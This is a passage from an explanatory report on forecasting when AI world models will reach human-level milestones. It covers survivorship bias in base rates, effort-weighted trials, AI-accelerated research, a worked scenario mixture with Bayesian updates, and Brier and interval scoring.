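All three of the AI cases succeeded, as did all 11 on Davidson's list. Suppose that 100 research programmes start in the same year. Forty succeed, half of them within 25 years, and the other 60 fail. Someone who studies only the successes will conclude that a programme has a 50% chance of success within 25 years, when the true figure is 20%.

Davidson admits this bias and tries to correct for it. His optimistic reading of the scientific record gives a 50% chance of AGI within 50 years of effort, and his conservative one gives 25% within 100 years. The size of the correction is a guess, because nobody has a good list of the failures. The durations are also biased. A list compiled today can't include programmes that will succeed after another 40 years, so success appears to take less time than it does.

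The remedy is to pick programmes by how they looked at the start and follow them forward. This is nearly possible in mathematics, because people write down conjectures long before anyone proves them. The research group AI Impacts studied notable conjectures that it had not selected for difficulty, and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. Davidson considers this the best data of any comparison class he used, but the least relevant. A proof may need only one person with one idea, while a robot's common sense needs data, computers and engineering.

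A more relevant list for world models would cover the research directions that AI conferences promoted in, say, 1990 and 2005, and show which of them reached their stated goals. It would include Dyna and many methods that few people now remember. Until someone compiles such a list, 1/28 is best treated as optimistic, because it is based on three famous successes.

### Counting effort instead of years

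Counting calendar years gives 1995 and 2026 equal weight, although far more people now work on world models. AMI and Odyssey alone have raised over $1.3 billion. If more research effort produces more progress, recent years should count for more.

The simplest change is to treat each researcher-year as a trial. Most researcher-years in a growing field are recent or still to come, so with Laplace's prior this change raises Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%. But it assumes that the ten-thousandth researcher-year is as likely to succeed as the tenth, even though researchers tend to find the easier ideas first.

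Davidson prefers to count each 1% increase in the field's total researcher-years as a trial, so going from 100 to 101 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 10,100. A field that grows at a constant percentage rate gets the same number of trials each year, and faster growth gives more. US research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, which gives about four trials a year. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11.4% a year over the two decades to 2019, which gives about eleven. Using these trials instead of calendar years raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

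Nobody has published a comparable count for world-model research. Suppose its total researcher-years have grown by 30% a year since 2022 and continue to do so. That gives about 26 trials a year. If a field growing at 4.3% would have an even chance of success after 75 years, or about 317 trials, the chance of success in the next five years is

132/(317 + 105 + 132) ≈ 24%

where 105 is the number of trials since 2022 and 132 is the number in the next five years. In calendar years the same assumptions gave 6%. Growth therefore matters about as much as the choice of comparison cases, and the forecaster has to guess it.

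Funding is a poor guide to that growth. AMI plans to spend first on computing power, and a company that hires a researcher away from a university doesn't add to the world's total number of researchers. Secrecy can also make effort less productive. LeCun argues that researchers slow themselves down as they become more secretive, because others can't check or extend their work. H-JEPA shows the benefits of openness, since Li and colleagues published their follow-up only about a month later.

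### AI systems as researchers

AI systems may also add to research effort without new hires. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to estimate these two shares.

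OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

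These figures measure AI's share of the work, not the speed of research. If AI instantly did the work that takes up 26% of a project's time, the project would still take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. As of September 2026, nobody had shown that AI assistance had doubled the pace of research for any sustained period. Both companies also mainly build language models, so their experience may not apply to a laboratory whose work has to wait for robots.

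The pace could still change quickly if better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Davidson uses a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects new research. Davidson follows Jones in taking φ to be less than 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology's growth rate stayed roughly constant.

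To add the feedback loop, let AI do the research, so that L grows in proportion to A^θ. Progress then depends on the sum φ + θ. Suppose the first doubling of A takes one year. If the sum is 1, every doubling takes a year, and ten doublings take ten years. If it is 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 3.3 years. If it is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take 75 years. All three cases include the loop, but only the second leads to an explosion. To predict an explosion, a forecaster would therefore need evidence not only that AI helps with research, but also that successive improvements are getting quicker after allowing for the growth in staff and computing power.

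### What a doubled pace would change

For a moderate version, suppose that event 2 needs ten more years of work at the present pace, starting from the end of 2026, and that the pace doubles after two years. By the end of 2028, researchers have done two years of the work. The remaining eight years of work take four, so the event happens at the end of 2032, after six years instead of ten.

This assumes that every part of the work speeds up. Suppose instead that 40% of it, spread evenly, is robot trials and data collection that continue at their present speed. Of the eight years of work left in 2028, this physical work would take 3.2 years, and the other 4.8 years would shrink to 2.4. If the tasks happen one after another, they take 5.6 years in total, and the event happens in about August 2034. Even if AI did everything else instantly from 2028, the physical work would delay the event until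 early 2032.

Some physical work can go faster if someone pays for it. For example, 100 robots working eight hours a day could match the 6,692 hours in RoboJEPA's public datasets in under nine days. Collecting varied data is harder than collecting many hours of it, because someone has to find different homes and objects and keep the robots working in each home.

Experiments that depend on one another limit the speed of research the most. Zhang and colleagues name a test of H-JEPA on a physical robot as a next step. If the arm drops the cube, they will have to find out why, retrain the model and try again, and they can't start a new round until they finish the previous one. A faster programmer shortens the retraining but not the time the arm takes to move. Simulators avoid that wait only where they are accurate, and they may not be accurate about contact between objects, which is one of the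 things a new world model is supposed to learn.

Event 2 doesn't require a robot, because its test uses video clips. Its slow steps are more likely to be collecting suitable footage, long training runs and testing toddlers for the human baseline, though a laboratory could test the toddlers in advance. Event 3 has even fewer physical steps if the unfamiliar setting is a computer game, and thousands of copies of the game can run at once. The same doubling in research speed should therefore bring event 3 forward by more than it would a kitchen robot with a toddler's common sense.

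## How to build, state and revise the forecast

A scenario mixture combines base rates with technical arguments, because base rates don't account for what researchers have learned about the methods, and the technical arguments don't come with dates. The forecaster defines the target event and the route to it, lists a few scenarios, and gives each one a weight. The forecaster then estimates dates separately for each scenario and combines them in a weighted sum. The last step is to state the result in a form that others can check and name the observations that would change it.

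The sum is

P(event by year t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + … + wₙPₙ(t)

where wⱼ is the probability that the world is of kind j, and Pⱼ(t) is the chance of the event by year t in that kind of world. The worlds must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, so that the weights add up to 1. *Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis* (2026) gives the same formula for whole probability distributions, with scenario forecasting in economics and business as a main application.

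### A worked example for event 3

Event 3, learning new concepts from human amounts of experience, needs strict wording because GPT-6 Astra's games arguably meet an easy version of it. In this example, the secret environments depend on a rule that is awkward to express in familiar concepts, and the system gets no more trials than human newcomers need. Only systems trained mainly on sensory data count, defined here as those that use less than a tenth of their training computation on text.

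All the numbers in the example are illustrative. They show how the method works and are not estimates to adopt.

The forecaster considers three scenarios. In the first, present methods are enough, given larger models, more data and ordinary engineering. In the second, one or two ideas are missing. In the third, much more is missing, and today's research programmes are mostly preparation for something else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) divides expert opinion on AGI in a similar way. LLMs drafted most of this report for the research organisation RAND, and its human authors checked it. It associates the view that scaling is enough with dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, the view that targeted innovations are needed with the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and the view that deep learning will hit fundamental limits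 with the 2050s or later.

| World | Weight | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods scale | 25% | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| One or two ideas are missing | 50% | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Much more is missing | 25% | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| **Total** | 100% | 25.5% | 50% | 74.5% |

The total for 2031, for example, is

0.25 × 60% + 0.50 × 20% + 0.25 × 2% = 15% + 10% + 0.5% = 25.5%

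The weights should come from the technical arguments about scaling and its obstacles, but the dates need separate reasons. Even if present methods scale, the chance of success by 2031 is only 60%, because someone still has to collect the data, train the model and run the test.

A simple model can check the middle row. Suppose either one or two ideas are missing, with equal probability, and researchers have a 10% chance per year of finding each idea once they can start on it. The chance that they have found everything they need is then about 25% after five years, 46% after ten and 74% after twenty. The middle row starts a little lower and ends higher, which is reasonable if engineers need time to use an idea and research effort keeps growing. The bottom row is the hardest to defend because nobody in that scenario knows what is missing.

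A forecaster more impressed by the scaling curves might choose weights of 50%, 35% and 15%, which would give totals of 37%, 64% and 83%. Changing the dates can matter about as much. With the original weights, lowering the middle world's chance by 2036 from 50% to 30% lowers the 2036 total from 50% to 40%. Two people with different totals can compare their tables to see whether they disagree about the weights or the dates.

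The totals also imply a hazard rate. In the example, the annual rate is about 6% until 2031, 8% from then until 2036, and 7% over the following decade. Some people expect either a breakthrough by about 2030 or a wait of decades, which requires a high hazard rate that then drops sharply. The researchers, computers and half-finished ideas of 2030 would still be there in 2031, so a forecaster who expects such a drop should be able to explain what would cause it.

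### Updating on a robot result

Zhang and colleagues name, as a next step for H-JEPA, closed-loop control of a physical robot, in which the robot sees the result of each action and plans again. A forecaster could check whether, by the end of 2027, an outside laboratory has used the published recipe unchanged and its robot has completed at least half of a set of ordinary manipulation tasks in rooms that were not in the training data.

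"Unchanged" needs a definition because the plain recipe failed on varied robot video until Zhang and colleagues added the inverse-dynamics loss. In the example, the published recipe is the version with that loss, and "unchanged" means that nothing else is added to it.

The forecaster next estimates how likely the observation is in each world. The likelihoods are 0.6 if present methods scale, 0.2 if one or two ideas are missing and 0.1 if much more is missing. The last is above zero because a robot could manage ordinary tasks without being able to form new concepts. The forecaster then uses Bayes' rule to get the new weights, multiplying each old weight by its likelihood and dividing each product by the sum of all three.

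| World | Old weight | Likelihood | Product | New weight if it happens | New weight if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods scale | 25% | 0.6 | 15% | 55% | 14% |
| One or two ideas are missing | 50% | 0.2 | 10% | 36% | 55% |
| Much more is missing | 25% | 0.1 | 2.5% | 9% | 31% |

The products add up to 27.5%, the forecaster's overall probability of the observation. For the last column, the forecaster uses the chance that the observation does not happen, so the first world gets 25% × 0.4 = 10% out of a total of 72.5%.

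If the robot works, the chance of event 3 by 2036 rises from 50% to about 68%; otherwise it falls to about 43%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these two figures average 50%, because the original estimate already included any rise the forecaster expected.

The calculation assumes that the observation changes only the weights on the worlds. A working robot might also attract funding that brings the dates forward within each world, which would need a separate adjustment.

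A result can also be missing simply because nobody ran the test. Suppose that in every world there is an 80% chance that a laboratory runs it. The likelihood of 0.6 in the first world is then an 80% chance that the test is run times a 75% chance that it succeeds. If a laboratory runs the test and fails, the weights become about 10%, 57% and 33%, but if nobody runs it, the weights do not change.

Time passing without the event is evidence too. If event 3 has not happened by the end of 2031, the weights become about 13%, 54% and 33%. The chance that it happens in the next five years is then

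(50 − 25.5) / (100 − 25.5) ≈ 33%

This is higher than the 25.5% for the first five years. The failure makes the fast world less likely, but in the middle world, researchers have now reached the period when they are likely to find the missing ideas and use them.

News that is about equally likely in all three worlds should barely change their weights. For example, Li and colleagues raised success in the ant's maze by changing only the planner and kept the same abstractions. A forecaster would expect a better planner about equally in each world.

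### Stating the result

Suppose a founder says in December 2026 that human-level abstraction is "three to five years" away. That means some time between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. It doesn't tell anyone which event the founder has in mind, which systems count, or how likely the date is to fall in that range. Only the founder can supply the missing parts. For someone who accepts the numbers in the example, a proper statement would be:

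> As of 31 December 2026, the chance that a system trained mainly on sensory data achieves event 3, as worded above, is about 10% by the end of 2028, 25% by the end of 2031 and 50% by the end of 2036. The chance that this will not have happened by the end of 2046 is 25%. These figures allow for funding cuts and legal limits on training. The chance by the end of 2036 is 90% if present methods scale, 50% if one or two ideas are missing, and 10% if much more is missing.

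The 10% for 2028 is based on the assumption that the chance rises evenly until 2031. On the same assumption, this forecaster gives "three to five years" only about a 10% chance of being right.

The dates in the statement are quantiles, meaning dates by which the probability reaches a given level. Giving several quantiles shows how lopsided the forecast is. FutureSearch's 80% interval for AMI's first release begins 14 months before the median and ends 32 months after it, because a project can run late by much more than it can run early. In the example forecast, the 75% quantile falls just after 2046. The table doesn't extend far enough to give a 90% quantile, so a forecaster who wants an 80% interval has to add a later date, such as 2100.

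A forecast should state in its own sentence the chance that human-level abstraction will not arrive by some distant date, because a median does not show it. Sarma and colleagues note that LeCun qualified his ten-year figure by saying the distribution "has a long tail".

A condition belongs in the same sentence as the number, since people quote numbers without the sentences around them. Suppose another forecaster gives the event a 50% chance by 2036 if funding stays at its 2026 level or higher. If funding has an 80% chance of staying that high, and the event has a 30% chance if it doesn't, the unconditional probability is 46%. The conditional figures are still worth publishing because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a figure of 20% on its own doesn't help officials judge whether a given policy would change the probability. They recommend forecasts for different investment or diplomatic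 choices.

Finally, the statement gives the figure for each world because a total of 50% can arise in very different ways. A single model might give 50% by 2036. The mixture gets the same total from worlds at 90%, 50% and 10%. To measure the difference, treat the event as a variable that is 1 if it happens by 2036 and 0 if it doesn't. Its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average variance within the worlds is

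0.25 × 0.09 + 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.17

The other 0.08 comes from not knowing which world is the real one, so settling the technical dispute would remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured this way. Likewise, if two members of a group forecast 50% and 64% because they weight the worlds differently, the group should report both figures, since an average of 57% would hide the reason for the gap.

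### Whether precise numbers mislead

The weights in the example look more scientific than they are. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster needs similar past cases or a reliable theory to justify a probability to a sceptic. Without either, they say, the probability is a guess, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates was 12%, at least a hundred times the lower quartile of the superforecasters' estimates.

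They criticize the use of extinction forecasts in public policy. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and think companies may find them helpful. Part of the criticism still applies to event 3. Event 3 has comparison cases, but the five-year estimate for event 2 ranged from 1% to 50% depending on the comparison cases and start date chosen. No theory yields a weight of 25% for the world in which present methods scale.

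Another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less well here. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts, scored logarithmically, to reliably detect a forecaster who wrongly rounds every tiny probability up to 1%. That is a serious problem for forecasts of extinction risk, but forecasts of 25% or 50% are much easier to check. The main difficulty in checking a forecast of event 3 is the long wait for the outcome.

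The usual reply is that vague words contain the same guesses but make them harder to examine. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but their written advice to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote it expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

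Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) and test whether numerical detail carries information. They rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics, made by 1,832 people, to the precision of various verbal scales. If the detail had been noise, rounding would not have made the forecasts less accurate. The table shows how much rounding increased the average error.

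| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters (top 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, like "we judge" or its absence | 31% | 562% |
| Three categories, like low, medium and high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| The seven categories that US intelligence guidelines recommended in 2015 | 0.7% | 6% |

The superforecasters' average losses are huge partly because their errors were small to begin with and partly because a few questions pull up the averages. Their median losses were 142%, 55% and 1.7%. Barbara Mellers, a co-author, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about "false precision" can be real, but that verbal phrases and overly coarse scales made geopolitical forecasts less accurate.

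This is good evidence against using words like "possible", but it doesn't justify stating a forecast to a decimal place. Rounding to seven well-chosen categories reduced ordinary forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. The forecasts looked ahead only 76 days on average, so the study can't show that anyone can tell 25% from 35% for an event in 2036. A sensible compromise is to keep 25.5% in the working so readers can check the sum, and to publish "about 25%".

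The numbers are most useful for exposing the argument, because they let a critic object to a specific estimate, such as the 20% in the middle row of the table, rather than only agree or disagree with "a fair chance within a decade." They are less useful as a single figure to plan around. A plan that works only if event 3 happens in 2036 is a bad plan, even if 2036 is the best available median. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios.

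### Common errors

A median should never appear alone, because forecasts with the same median can differ widely in their probabilities for other dates. The mixture in the example has a median of 2036 and a 25% chance by 2031. Another forecast could have the same median but a 5% chance by 2031 and a 95% chance by 2041. A laboratory deciding whether to have safeguards ready by 2031 would treat the two very differently.

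It is also a mistake to split a goal into steps and then multiply their chances as if the steps were independent. Four obstacles, each with a 50% chance of being overcome, would give 6%. The correct method is to estimate each step's chance given that the earlier ones succeeded. If researchers have overcome one obstacle, their method is probably better than expected, so the later chances should rise. If the chances are 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the product is 25%. This covers only one route to the goal, so the forecaster also has to add the chance of reaching it another way.

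Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy and adds that sceptics are tempted to list more stages. One of his examples is Nate Silver's article on the "six stages of doom" facing Donald Trump's first campaign. Jeff Kaufman had used stages to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he replies that listing the steps makes people think them through and helps avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects will take. Before he built the model, he had also fixed the probability at which he would sign up. Both points are fair. Stages help to find what could go wrong, if the forecaster uses conditional probabilities. The scenario mixture also helps, because its weights account for the main shared cause, which is how good present methods are.

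Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice when it is reported in several places. Suppose the robot result appears first in a company announcement, then in a paper about the same trial. A forecaster who treats the two reports as separate evidence would move the weights to 80%, 18% and 2%, and the chance by 2036 to 81% instead of the correct 68%. Expert forecasts create the same problem. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Forecasts from experts who have all read the same benchmark results are also not fully independent.

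Changing the event without saying so may be the most damaging error. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Switching between these definitions moves the forecast by 69 years. Forecasters can also make this error after an event has been achieved. If GPT-6 Astra's games satisfied a forecaster's wording of event 3, the forecaster should record it as achieved, even if the result feels less impressive than expected. The stricter version can go on a new line, with its own date of entry.

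### Scoring the forecast

A score turns a forecast and its outcome into a measure of error. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For the forecast of 25.5% by 2031, the score would be

- (1 − 0.255)² ≈ 0.56 if event 3 happens by then
- (0 − 0.255)² ≈ 0.07 if it does not

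*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 25.5% chance and says so expects a score of about 0.19. Saying 50% to be safe gives 0.25 whatever happens, and saying 60% to attract attention gives an expected score of 0.31.

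For a range of dates, forecasters can use the interval score, another proper score. It adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing it:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval. The example's 50% interval runs roughly from the end of 2031 to the end of 2046, so its width is 15 years, α is 0.5 and each year between the event and the interval adds 4 points. If event 3 happens at the end of 2029, two years before the interval begins, the score is 15 + 4 × 2 = 23. A forecaster with a narrower 50% interval, from the end of 2030 to the end of 2033, would score 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. But if the event came at the end of 2046, the narrower interval would score 3 + 4 × 13 = 55 and the wider one 15. A practical drawback of the interval score is that nobody can calculate the final figure until the event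 happens.

One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event with a 25% chance happens a quarter of the time. No one has a track record in forecasting AGI either, because those forecasts have not yet resolved, as Sarma and colleagues note. They also cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

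Forecasters can get earlier feedback by scoring the intermediate observations. The mixture assigns the robot result a 27.5% chance by the end of 2027, so forecasters can calculate its first Brier score in January 2028. A forecaster who publishes twenty such predictions will soon have a modest track record. Forecasters who do well on short, well-defined questions may not do as well at predicting a date in 2036, but repeated failure on the short questions would be a good reason to distrust the longer forecast.

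### Signs to watch

The table lists observations that could change the forecast for event 3. The AMI dates come from LeCun's statements and FutureSearch's forecasts. The other deadlines are illustrative. A forecaster should write down the likelihood of each observation in each world before its deadline.

| By | Sign | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | AMI finishes refining its model | Little change unless AMI releases the model or allows an independent test |
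| End of 2027 | AMI's model is in industrial use | More weight on present methods only if one model copes with many unfamiliar factories |
| End of 2027 | The published H-JEPA recipe works on physical robots | Weights of 55/36/9 if it does and 14/55/31 if it doesn't |
| End of 2027 | An AMI world model beats frontier LLMs on a recognised benchmark | A win favours the sensory route; no win means little if AMI has released nothing |
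| End of 2028 | A hierarchical model learns to plan from video without action records | One possible missing idea found |
| End of 2028 | A hierarchical model learns steps of varying length | Progress on actions such as "book a flight", which have no fixed duration |
| End of 2028 | A latent-prediction model learns ARC-AGI-3's secret games in as few moves as people | Much more weight on present methods, though the games allow familiar concepts |
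| End of 2028 | AI systems automate more than half of AI research | Earlier dates in the world where one or two ideas are missing |

Zhang and colleagues list learning from action-free video and using steps of varying length among their future directions, so laboratories may well try both. If several serious attempts fail, the forecaster should assign more probability to the scenario in which much more is missing.

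Sarma and colleagues propose the last sign as one of the triggers for revising long timelines. Another is an AI system that can complete, without help, software projects that last several weeks. They caution that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace, so faster results would be stronger evidence than automation alone.

For the dispute about scaling itself, Sarma and colleagues would watch models whose training costs $10 billion or more. They expect benchmark scores to rise whichever side is right, so the useful evidence is whether these models also improve on unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long problems with many steps. If they don't, despite the extra computation, forecasters should assign less probability to the world in which present methods scale, at least for LLMs. The corresponding test for the sensory version of event 3 is to train a much larger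 latent-prediction model on more varied video and test it in environments it has never seen.

An annual review is too slow if event 3 could happen before 2031. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about AGI and recommend tracking several indicators continuously. A forecaster with less time could review the table every three months, keep each old version, and write one sentence explaining each changed number.
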